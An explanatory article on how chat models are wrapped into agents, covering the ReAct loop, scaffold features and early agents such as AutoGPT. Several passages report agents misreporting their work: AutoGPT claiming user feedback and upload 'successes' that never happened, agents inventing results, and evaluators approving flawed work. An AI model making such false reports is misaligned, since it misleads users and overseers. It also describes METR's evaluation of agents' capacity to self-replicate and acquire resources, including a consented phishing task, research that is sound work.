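# Agents Built by Wrapping Chat Models: How They Work, How They Perform on Long Tasks, and What Limits Them

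## What turns a chat model into an agent?

A language model agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, with a language model choosing what to do at each one. People use such agents to repair software, search the web and buy things. Most are built around a chat model, which is a language model trained to reply to messages. On its own, a chat model produces some text and then stops. In an agent, ordinary software calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. This software is called the scaffold, though many engineers say "harness" or "wrapper". The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold.

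### One call to a chat model

A call to a chat model begins with a piece of text, the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software splits the prompt into tokens (word pieces, each with its own number), the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns these back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The call then ends without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so nothing from the conversation remains in the model.

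A chat seems continuous only because software sends the old messages along with each new one. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models normally send the full history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. They can also write some of the model's "earlier replies" themselves, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but this only changes where the history is stored. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, conclude that any persistence a language model agent appears to have depends on how someone selects, summarises and re-inserts its earlier text.

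The context window limits how much text anyone can re-insert. It is the amount of text a model can handle in one call, including instructions, tool descriptions, documents, results and the model's own reply. Current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so a model may use the text poorly even when all of it fits.

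A single call ends with the reply, which also explains why a chat model pursues no goal beyond it. If someone asks how to fix a program and the answer is wrong, the call has no step that would detect the error. Early chat training had the same structure. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a one-step decision problem in which the model gets a prompt, writes a response and receives a score for that response. The episode then ends, so the problem excludes anything that happens after the reply.

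Newer training takes the model through many steps in an environment and rewards it for completing the task. A model trained this way may well have learned to persist across steps, so it is safer to say that a single call has "no goal beyond the reply" than to say this of everything the network has learned. But even this model stops at the end of its reply, and something outside it has to make the next call.

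### The loop

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes a system without a loop as a generator, because it answers once and stops. The loop that turns a chat model into an agent is short.

```
history = instructions + list of tools + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(history)         # one call
    history = history + reply      # reasoning, and perhaps an action
    if reply contains no action:
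        return reply               # finished, stuck, or asking the user
    result = run(reply.action)     # ordinary software does this part
    history = history + result
    if the step limit is reached:
        return "stopped"
```

These lines don't check whether the agent has reached the goal. By convention, the task usually ends when the model replies without an action.

The pattern comes from *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), whose title joins "reasoning" and "acting". They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, with one to six worked examples, without changing its weights. Each example was a human-written record of thoughts, actions and observations. For question answering, the model could take three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

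Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of available actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $A$ interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. A thought, which is an element of $L$, only adds to the text that the model reads on the next step, like a note written for later use.

Writing down thoughts seemed to help ReAct, though by how much depended on the task. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems with task-specific training in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 10 points higher in WebShop, a simulated online shop. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly. The same model scored 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts, and 29.4%, slightly higher than ReAct, when it reasoned without acting.

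*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the better results. It finds that performance in tasks like ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, the written reasoning got too much credit in 2022. The objection does not apply to the loop itself, which is still in use. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the agents that made the idea popular in 2023, elaborated on it. *SkVM* (2026) still describes language model agents as working in a ReAct loop, and *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same short loop to robots. Today's scaffolds add planners, memory stores and subagents around the loop.

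### Fixing a failing test in five calls

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off any order of 100 euros or more, and one of the tests for its software fails. A programmer types, "One of the tests fails. Find out why and fix it." The scaffold offers the model three tools, for running commands, reading files and changing files.

On the first call, the model's input contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the programmer's request, but no code. The model writes that the first step is to find out which test fails, and proposes the command that runs all the tests. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output, which shows that eleven tests passed and one, in `test_cart.py`, failed because an order of exactly 100 cost 100 instead of the expected 90.

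The second prompt contains all of the first, then the model's reply, then the test output. The model generates a note that the discount seems to be missing exactly at the threshold, along with a request to read `cart.py`. The scaffold appends the file's text, which includes the line `if amount > 100`.

On the third call, the model's input includes the faulty line. The model writes that the comparison excludes 100 and proposes replacing `>` with `>=`. The scaffold makes the change and appends a short confirmation.

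On the fourth call, a careful model runs the tests again rather than announcing success, because the confirmation shows only that the file changed. The scaffold appends the result, which shows that twelve tests passed. On the fifth call, the model receives the whole record, from the programmer's request to the test results, and writes a two-sentence summary without an action, so the loop ends.

The model read this task from the beginning five times because each prompt started with the entire previous prompt. Codex works the same way. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one so that its servers can reuse computation from the earlier call. Without that reuse, long tasks would quickly get expensive. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt contains about 100,000 tokens, and all hundred prompts together contain about five million. Eventually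 the history outgrows the context window, so the scaffold has to shorten it, and the model continues from the shorter version.

The agent's goal comes partly from the programmer's request, which the scaffold includes in every call to the model. If the scaffold dropped that sentence after the second call, the model would have to infer the purpose from the remaining text. The software supplies the instruction to repeat, without which the work would have stopped after the first command. The trained model also contributes, because it runs the tests again after the edit even though nothing in the ten lines of code forces it to.

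Memory is similarly split between the model's weights and a text record of the task. The weights hold general knowledge, such as the meaning of `>=`. The scaffold stores the record of what happened during the task and decides how much of it goes into the next prompt. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phronix* that when the scaffold selects badly, the agent has to reconstruct from scratch whatever the prompt leaves out.

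An agent's ability to act comes almost entirely from the software around the model. The model can only output text, though it still determines which command is proposed. Guo and colleagues stress that the scaffold can check, refuse or repair a proposed action before it is executed.

### What the agent cannot see

In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of a driver who wants to change lanes. While watching the road ahead, the driver can't see the cars in the next lane, but needs to know where they are to move over safely. The driver has to remember the last look in the mirror and work out where those cars are now.

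The coding agent is in the same position, as it sees one file or one command's output at a time. The formal name for such a situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, and its parts are easier than the name. At step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$: the contents of every file, the versions of the installed programs and so on. The agent does not get to see $s_t$. It gets an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a test, and takes an action $a_t$. The state and the action then determine how probable each next state is, which researchers write as $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. What the agent has to go on is its history,

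$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

together with the goal. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the rule, explicit or not, that gives the probability of each action after that history. For a language model agent *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the goal, the actions and the observations all in natural language, and only the state stays out of sight. "Decision-making" below means the working of the policy.

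Even with a complete history, the model still has to work out the current state of things. In the example, the file contains `>=` after the third call, but the prompt for the fourth call still includes the old text with `>`, because the model read the file before changing it. To know what the file now contains, the model has to combine the old text with the later edit. Keeping an accurate account of the present situation from everything observed and done so far is called state tracking. It is harder after three hundred edits than after the single edit to one file in this example.

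An agent tracks the state of the world using knowledge of how the world behaves. Russell and Norvig divide this knowledge into how things change by themselves (an overtaking car will be closer than it was a moment ago) and what the agent's own actions do. The same knowledge lets an agent predict what will follow from an action, and "world model" here means whatever in the agent makes such predictions possible. In a chat model, this may be no more than a set of learned regularities about code, shops or web pages, and it need not resemble a map or a simulation.

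Predictions alone do not settle what to do, since the agent also needs to know which prospects are good ones. The action value is how well things can be expected to go if the agent takes a given action now:

$$Q^{\pi}(c_t, a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{total future reward} \mid c_t,\ a \text{ now, then follow } \pi].$$

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, measured something close to this in WebShop. To find the value of clicking on a product, they had the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged how well the resulting purchases matched the request. This value depends on the agent that continues, so a click that a skilled agent could turn into a good purchase may have little value for a less skilled one.

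### Four kinds of mistake

Russell and Norvig draw the most complete of their agents as a chain of four questions: what the world is like now, what it will be like after a given action, how good that would be, and what to do. An agent can go wrong at any of them. In the online shop it might go like this:

1. The agent has the current state wrong. It takes the old text of `cart.py` for the present one and tries to make the same edit again.
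2. The agent has the state right and mispredicts a consequence. It lowers the threshold to 99 and expects this to repair the test without affecting any other order.
3. The prediction is right and the value is wrong. The agent foresees that deleting the test would leave the other eleven passing and customers overcharged, and rates this as highly as a real repair.
4. The agent has all of that right, down to which action is best, and then writes a different action.

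These failures can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct agents sometimes repeated their previous thoughts and actions, and classified this as a reasoning error. Suppose the shop agent runs the tests three times in a row without changing anything. It may have lost track of the earlier runs, predicted a different result, or overestimated the benefit of checking again. The network may also represent the better action without that representation determining what the model writes. Luo and colleagues make the same point about looping agents, whose behaviour alone does not reveal whether they misrepresented their situation, misjudged the consequences, or made a sound evaluation and did not use it.

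A chat model is a single network that turns text into text, and nobody designed it with these four parts. It may choose some good actions by habit, without predicting their outcomes, as Russell and Norvig's simplest agent does when it brakes on detecting brake lights. Action value also doesn't fit neatly into this division. An agent that overrates an action may have mispredicted its outcome, or predicted the outcome correctly but misjudged how good it was. Only the first error is a failure of its world model.

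The central question about these agents is which mistakes cause most of their failures. One answer is that agents fail mainly because the model inside them represents and predicts its world poorly, and that their decision-making is good enough given those representations and predictions. Researchers can test this by putting the true state and a reliable forecast of each action in the agent's prompt. The agent should then rarely fail, and if it keeps choosing badly, the explanation is wrong.

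## What do scaffolds add to the basic loop?

The basic loop gives the model whatever text the tools return, keeps all of it until the context window is full, carries out the first action the model proposes, and ends when the model stops proposing actions. Engineers have added something at each of these points. Some additions help the model track the current state of the task through clearer file displays, summaries, notes and memory. Others help it choose what to do by planning ahead, comparing several possible actions or checking the result, and a few do both.

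### Tools and files arranged for a model

Most software tools are designed for people. A Linux shell, which runs typed commands, may return thousands of lines for one search and nothing after a successful edit. A person can skim the long output and knows that no output means the edit worked. For a model, every line takes up space in the context window, and irrelevant text can make its work worse. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced an interface designed for models.

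Their file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. To change a file, the model names a range of lines and writes the replacement. If a syntax checker finds that the edit has broken the code, the scaffold discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Otherwise the viewer immediately displays the new version. If a search has more than 50 matches, the scaffold shows none of them and tells the model to narrow the search. When a command produces no output, the scaffold tells the model that the command ran successfully.

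Most of what scaffolds add gives the model current information about its environment. In the online shop example, the model had to infer on its own that the old line with `>` was out of date. SWE-agent shows the edited file immediately after an edit. It also shortens all but the last five observations to one line each, partly to remove outdated file contents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a note to the conversation when a file the model read earlier has changed, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

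Yang and colleagues tested parts of the interface on 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. With the full interface, the model solved 18.0% of the tasks. The rate fell to 10.3% without the edit command, to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files, and to 15.0% when the prompt kept every old observation in full. The last difference is only nine tasks, so it could be luck.

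A badly designed tool can be worse than none. Yang and colleagues also tried a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many editors for humans do. The model tended to go through every match, sometimes until it used up its budget or context window. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no special search tool. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats all such adaptations as transitional and proposes redesigning software so that machines can use it directly.

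### Summaries when the window fills

Once a conversation in Codex exceeds a set number of tokens, the scaffold replaces it with a much shorter version, a process called compaction. In an early implementation that Bolin describes, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and the next prompt started from that summary. Compaction is now automatic, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation.

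Compaction is difficult because the scaffold has to drop text before anyone knows what later steps will need. Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but can lose detailed instructions from early on. Suppose the shop's programmer mentioned at the start that gift cards must never get a discount. Two hundred steps later, the summary may include only the need to repair the discount rule, and nothing in the prompt would then stop the model from discounting gift cards. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. Compaction can also fail if one file is so large that it refills the window after every summary. Claude Code then stops after a few attempts and shows an error.

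Some models also work differently as the window fills. In a March 2026 post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Compaction alone did not solve this, so the engineers used resets, in which the scaffold ended the conversation and started a new agent with an empty window and a handover file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent had no other record of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer wrapped up early, and the resets became "dead weight".

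Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can recover information that is no longer in its context by fetching any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular edit, but the model still has to detect that something is missing.

### Notes and memory

Claude Code starts each session with an empty context window, so anything that should carry over has to be in a file. The user can write a file of standing instructions, and the agent keeps its own notes, for example on the user's preferences. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first. It leaves other text out of the prompt until the model needs it. For example, it at first gives the model only short descriptions of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds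 of work.

Notes are also useful within a single long run. Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, had the agent build a design program from an empty folder. The agent ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. It worked from four files: a specification, a plan with milestones, instructions on how to work, and a running record of finished work, next steps and the reasons for certain decisions. Choi considers these files the most important technique in the run but reports no run without them, so it is hard to know how much they contributed.

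Managed Agents can also revise their memories between sessions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes a feature, announced in May, that Anthropic calls "dreaming". It reviews an agent's recent work for recurring mistakes and facts worth keeping. In the workshop *Agents that remember* (2026), Anthropic taught developers to turn batches of old transcripts into structured memories in this way.

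Stored state can cause errors too. According to Guo and colleagues, long-running agents often fail because they keep the wrong information, can't find the right information, or treat old information as current. The shop agent makes this last error when it mistakes the old text of `cart.py` for the present one, and an outdated note in a memory file could cause the same error for months.

### Subagents

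A subagent is a second agent loop that the first one starts. The main model calls a tool with a description of a job, and the scaffold opens a new conversation with its own instructions, tools and context window. When the subagent finishes, the scaffold returns its summary to the main model as the tool's result. Anthropic recommends this for side tasks that would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that nobody will need again. For example, a subagent might read forty files to find the code that calculates discounts in a large online shop, then return a one-paragraph summary to the main model.

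Subagents mostly help with memory, though they can also divide up the work. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent can search and read code but not change it. Information can get lost in both directions. A subagent normally starts without the conversation so far, so it has the details about the gift cards only if the main model passes them on. Explore also doesn't load the user's file of standing instructions, which keeps it fast and cheap. The main model gets back only a summary, so it can't distinguish a subagent that found nothing from one that left something out. Several subagents that change the same files could also interfere with each other, so Claude Code can give each one its own copy of the project.

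Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a scaffold at the code editor company Cursor that coordinated thousands of agents. It ran continuously for a week and made most of the changes to an experimental web browser, which Cursor expected to have flaws.

### Task lists and planners

Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. The plan helps the model choose its next action, which can follow from the next item. It also helps the model track state, because it records what the agent has already done.

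A planner can also be a separate agent that runs before the main one. Anthropic's planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Without it, the model started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. Mistakes in a plan spread to everything that depends on it, so Anthropic told the planner to focus on what the product should do and leave the technical details for later.

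An agent may also stick to a plan for too long. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan. At the fourth step it realised that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick off items and an aversion to unticking them, though this is a guess about one run.

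### Written self-criticism

An agent that fails and starts again from scratch may well make the same mistake. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tried to prevent this with notes from earlier attempts:

1. An agent attempts the task. In the household game ALFWorld, this was a ReAct agent.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
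3. After a failure, a further model call reads the record and the score, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The scaffold stores this note, resets the environment and starts again with the note in the prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes.

In ALFWorld, the most successful evaluator was a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 further attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that could retry but got no notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt. Shinn and colleagues put the advantage of the notes at 22 percentage points.

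Much of the benefit seems to have come from correcting the agent's false beliefs about its situation, though Shinn and colleagues describe it as better decision-making. In one common mistake, the agent believed it was holding an object it didn't have and carried on for many steps. The notes eliminated almost all such cases. On questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia, a written reflection also improved results by 8 percentage points more than showing the model the record of its last attempt.

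Reflexion needs a way to detect failed attempts. In the question-answering experiments, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. Reflexion also needs a task that can be restarted, and restarting doesn't undo a real purchase or restore a deleted database. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the method with at most three notes, but its evaluator scores the agent after every action, which could catch mistakes sooner.

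### Several proposals and a rating

Instead of carrying out the first action the model proposes, a scaffold can ask for several and use further model calls to rate them. Suppose each proposal is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ proposals is good is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each proposal independently has probability $p = 0.6$ of being good, the chance that at least one of three is good is about 94%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the proposals often come from the same model reading the same prompt and so tend to share mistakes, and the rater still has to pick out a good one.

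Rating helps the agent choose between actions before carrying any of them out, so the rater has to estimate their action value, which requires some prediction of what they will lead to. This should help most when the model recognises good actions more reliably than it proposes them, and much less when the model is wrong about the situation. For example, if the prompt contains an old version of a file, all three proposals may repeat an edit that the agent has already made, and a rater with the same prompt may approve any of them.

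Search lets an agent look further ahead by following several lines of action and going back when one turns out badly. Guo and colleagues mention web agents that do this. To support search, the scaffold must either predict each outcome reliably or be able to undo its actions.

### Checks by tests or a second model

The basic loop can stop before the task is finished, so engineers add checks. Choi's agent ran tests and other automatic checks after each milestone, and had to fix any failures before moving on. Codex has had a `/goal` command since April 2026. According to Noqta's *OpenAI's Codex CLI Adds /goal Command for Long-Horizon Autonomous Coding* (2026), the command keeps the agent working until the agent judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget.

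This leaves the judgement to the agent, and models are not always good judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they confidently praised their own mediocre results, especially in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. It was easier to make a separate evaluator strict, but early versions found real problems and then justified approving the work anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grades were reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

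Checks help the agent in two ways. Test output shows it what the code does, and a grade helps it decide whether the result is good enough to stop or needs more work.

Scaffolds also add safeguards that run before an action. In one of Claude Code's modes, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can undo edits, but not actions on remote databases or other outside systems.

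### Four scaffolds

METR originally built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview model. Most of what the scaffold adds to the basic loop helps it choose the next action. Before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. With three actors and two raters, for example, a step would take six model calls instead of one.

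Codex is much closer to the basic loop, with a better tool for editing files, a plan tool, compaction and elaborate prompts. Before the user's first request, it adds the name of the current folder, any instructions from the developer and the user, and rules about which folders the agent may change and whether it may use the network. If the current folder changes during the task, Codex adds a new message instead of editing the old one, so that OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation. The prompt then names two folders, and the model has to use the later one.

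Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps. The scaffold adds memory files, compaction, permission checks and saved copies of files. METR found neither Codex nor Claude Code clearly better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. One possible reason is that users of both products usually check in on the work. METR's tests were fully automatic, with no user to reply, yet GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more "if you want".

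Anthropic's long-running scaffold, designed to build whole applications without human help, has a planner, a generator that writes the program, and an evaluator. In the first version, which used Claude Opus 4.5, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before writing any code, the generator exchanged files with the evaluator until they agreed on what would count as finished. For one part of a game editor, they settled on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program in a browser and graded it. If any grade was below a fixed threshold, the generator received detailed criticism.

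The engineer tested this design with a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced a program that looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version planned 16 features and produced a game the engineer could play, although a high wall blocked the way in one level. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much. This was one pair of runs, judged by the person who built the scaffold, so it is weak evidence of how large the improvement usually is.

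With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into separate features and moved the evaluation to the end. A run that built a music production program took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. The evaluator still caught serious omissions, such as a recording button that didn't record anything. It was most useful on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone, and an unnecessary expense on easier ones. Anthropic generally holds that every part of a scaffold reflects an assumption that the model can't do something by itself, and that such assumptions quickly go out of date.

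### Programs that redesign scaffolds

Adjusting a scaffold by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, describe a scaffold as

$$\mathcal{H} = (\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the prompts, $\mathcal{T}$ for the tools and $\mathcal{W}$ for the workflow, meaning the rules for how the model and the tools interact. The model inside is frozen, so its weights don't change. If $J(x, \mathcal{H}(x))$ is the score for the agent's output on a task $x$, the best scaffold is the one with the highest average score over the tasks of interest, $\mathcal{D}$:

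$$\mathcal{H}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[J(x, \mathcal{H}(x))].$$

There are too many possible scaffolds to try them all, so an earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), searches by building a tree of them. It starts with a simple scaffold. At each step, it chooses a parent from the tree, favouring scaffolds whose descendants have done well. A language model reads the parent's code and failures and proposes a change. HGM then tests the new scaffold and adds it to the tree.

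HGM was designed for coding agents, and many of its edits were wasted when it was used on planning tasks. In a search for a better shopping agent, 41.8% of its edits repeated a pattern it had already tried, and 19.4% targeted a kind of error that the parent hadn't made. HGM-Dual gives the editor a short history of the parent's ancestors, including what each edit changed and which errors became more or less common. It also creates three children from each parent and adds only the best one to the tree. The editor can improve anything in one child, and aims the other two at the parent's two most frequent kinds of error.

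Paul and colleagues tested HGM-Dual on planning trips of up to seven days, timed to the minute, and on filling shopping carts while following rules about budgets, delivery and coupons. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini, and the editor used the larger GPT-5.4. Each search could generate and score up to 4,000 plans.

| Scaffold | Trips with no errors | Carts with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple starting scaffold | 25.0% | 50.8% |
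| HGM | 30.4% | 50.8% |
| HGM adapted to planning | 56.3% | 60.8% |
| HGM-Dual | 64.4% | 66.7% |

Half of the 120 test tasks for each kind of planning were new to the search. The share of new trips with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the scaffold to tasks the search had already used. The errors are sorted by the rule that the plan broke, such as an impossible route or a product without a required feature, so the categories don't show whether the agent misunderstood the information it had or understood it and chose badly.

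More searching did not always help. HGM-Dual's shopping agent got 70.8% of the carts right after 1,000 plans, but 66.7% after 4,000. GEPA, another automatic method, reduced the shopping agent's accuracy from 50.8% to 42.9%. The search is also expensive, since testing improved agents on 1,000 tasks costs roughly $300 to $1,000 in model fees.

The benefits also depend on the model. With Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B in place of GPT-5.4-mini, HGM-Dual raised a partial-credit score from 32 to 42, but the share of completely correct plans stayed at 1.6%.

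## How did the first wrapper agents perform, and what was blamed?

In spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, two small open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, drew enormous attention by running the model in a loop. Both failed at most of the tasks users gave them, and people disagreed about whether better scaffolds around the model, better models or different training would fix them.

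### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima, the venture capitalist who wrote BabyAGI, first wanted GPT-4 to run a whole startup by itself. A friend came up with the name, a play on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* The design copied Nakajima's own working day, as Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East: start on the first item on a list in the morning, add tasks during the day, and reorder the list at night. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) divides the program into three functions, each of which sends its own prompt to the model:

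1. The execution function takes the first task on the list and has the model carry it out.
2. The creation function asks the model for new tasks in light of the result.
3. The prioritisation function has the model put the list in a new order, and the loop starts again.

In Nakajima's original version, carrying out a task meant only writing text about it. Other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet.

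Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, had released AutoGPT on 30 March. AutoGPT was closer to the ReAct loop. The user gave the agent a role and some goals. At each step, GPT-4 filled in a fixed form with its thoughts, a plan and a criticism of that plan. It also named one command, such as a web search. The scaffold could store earlier text in a database outside the context window and later fetch passages that seemed relevant.

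People liked these agents because a model that had only written answers now seemed able to do the work. The software was free, apart from OpenAI's charge for each call. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads or writing and testing programs. By 21 April, more than 100,000 people had starred AutoGPT on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. BabyAGI had 12,000 stars. The idea also alarmed people, especially after someone gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT.

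### What users found

In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, Avram Piltch describes asking AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented company. This took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. Piltch had specified that the company collected no user data, but the site's privacy policy stated that it might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. While writing a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT produced a plan to test the text on a group of users. About ten seconds later, its output stated that it had revised the tutorial based on their feedback, though there were no users.

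It also planned to upload the website to a server, which it had no way to do, and then wrote that it should focus on its "successes" with the transfer. An invented success does more harm in an agent than in a single answer, because the scaffold can feed it back to the model as part of the history, and later steps may then rely on something that never happened.

BabyAGI had trouble getting past the first item on its list. Piltch asked it for five Windows tutorials. The agent listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, but then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It repeated this until Piltch stopped the program.

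Other users had similar experiences. Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AutoGPT*, found some reports of useful market research but little that people couldn't already do with GPT-4 or Bing. Borretti, in *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, writes that agents commonly fail by returning to the same goals, endlessly splitting a task into subtasks that amount to "do the work", or wandering without getting anything done.

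One user who tried both agents was surprised that they went off track even when writing blog posts from a list, which seemed an easy task for a language model. In chats, this user had been correcting the model without realising how much the corrections helped. AutoGPT asked for approval before each step by default, but users could approve a hundred steps at once, and then nobody corrected it between steps.

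### METR's test of four agents

These were anecdotes, often from people who had spent only a few days with the software. METR ran a more systematic test, which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published in December as *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They wanted to know how close agents were to being able to earn money, acquire computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt when a strategy failed. They built four agents and gave each one attempt at twelve tasks, all easier than doing these things in the real world.

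The simplest scaffold let GPT-4 run commands and write down its reasoning. The others added a web browser, a search tool, file summaries and subagents. A person watched each run, mainly to prevent real harm, work around faulty tools, and override the model's refusals so that the test measured ability rather than willingness.

| Agent | Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed | Partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
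| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4 as released | Simple | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | Earlier version of GPT-4 | With browser and subagents | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4 as released | With browser and subagents | 4 | 0 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | With browser and subagents | 2 | 0 |

All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found the number of valid votes in an Austrian election on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. That makes nine successes in 48 runs. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, identifying two new employees of a company and installing a language model on a rented server.

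The agents often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but didn't recover when something went wrong. For one agent, more than half of the failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Other agents made up results, such as names and email addresses for new employees. Claude-assistant wrongly concluded that its login details for the phone service were invalid.

In the longest run that Kinniment and colleagues describe, they asked GPT-4-delegate to obtain a real student's Harvard password by sending a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part. The main agent told a subagent to research the student but didn't mention Harvard, so the subagent researched someone else with the same name, and the main agent based its draft email on the wrong person. It then summarised the real Harvard login page and tried to recreate it from the summary, but the copy was unconvincing. After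 more than a hundred actions, it got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site.

Many of these failures started with a false belief about who the target was, whether a password worked, or what another agent had been told. Claude-assistant, for example, had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the program was instead of looking, then tested its solution with a command that would have shut down the real scaffold had it been running on the same machine. But the agent could have looked for the program, so poor decision-making may be partly to blame even for this failure.

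The released GPT-4 completed four tasks with the richer scaffold and two with the simple one. Both extra tasks involved reading web pages, and the simple scaffold had no browser. METR had developed the richer scaffold's browser partly on the BBC task. With nearly the same rich scaffold, the earlier version of GPT-4 completed one task. OpenAI had trained the released version further to be helpful and harmless, but it also had a larger context window. Both the scaffold and the training may have helped, but with one run per task, neither comparison is strong evidence.

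### Three explanations

Seth Herd expected better scaffolds to bring large gains. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, published by the second week of April, Herd (2023) argued that scaffolds gave language models several parts of human thinking they otherwise lacked, including control over their attention to a goal, reflection, and a memory of what had happened during a task. Herd saw plenty of room for improvement because developers had built the first versions in days. He predicted that these techniques would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the model, and that the internet would be full of such agents within a year.

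Herd proposed fixing loops by asking the model whether its recent goals looked repetitive and letting the answer influence the next step. Mowshowitz also thought loops were easy to fix, and expected memory and focus to improve even without a better model. If they were right, GPT-4 should have become a capable agent once enough people had worked on the software around it.

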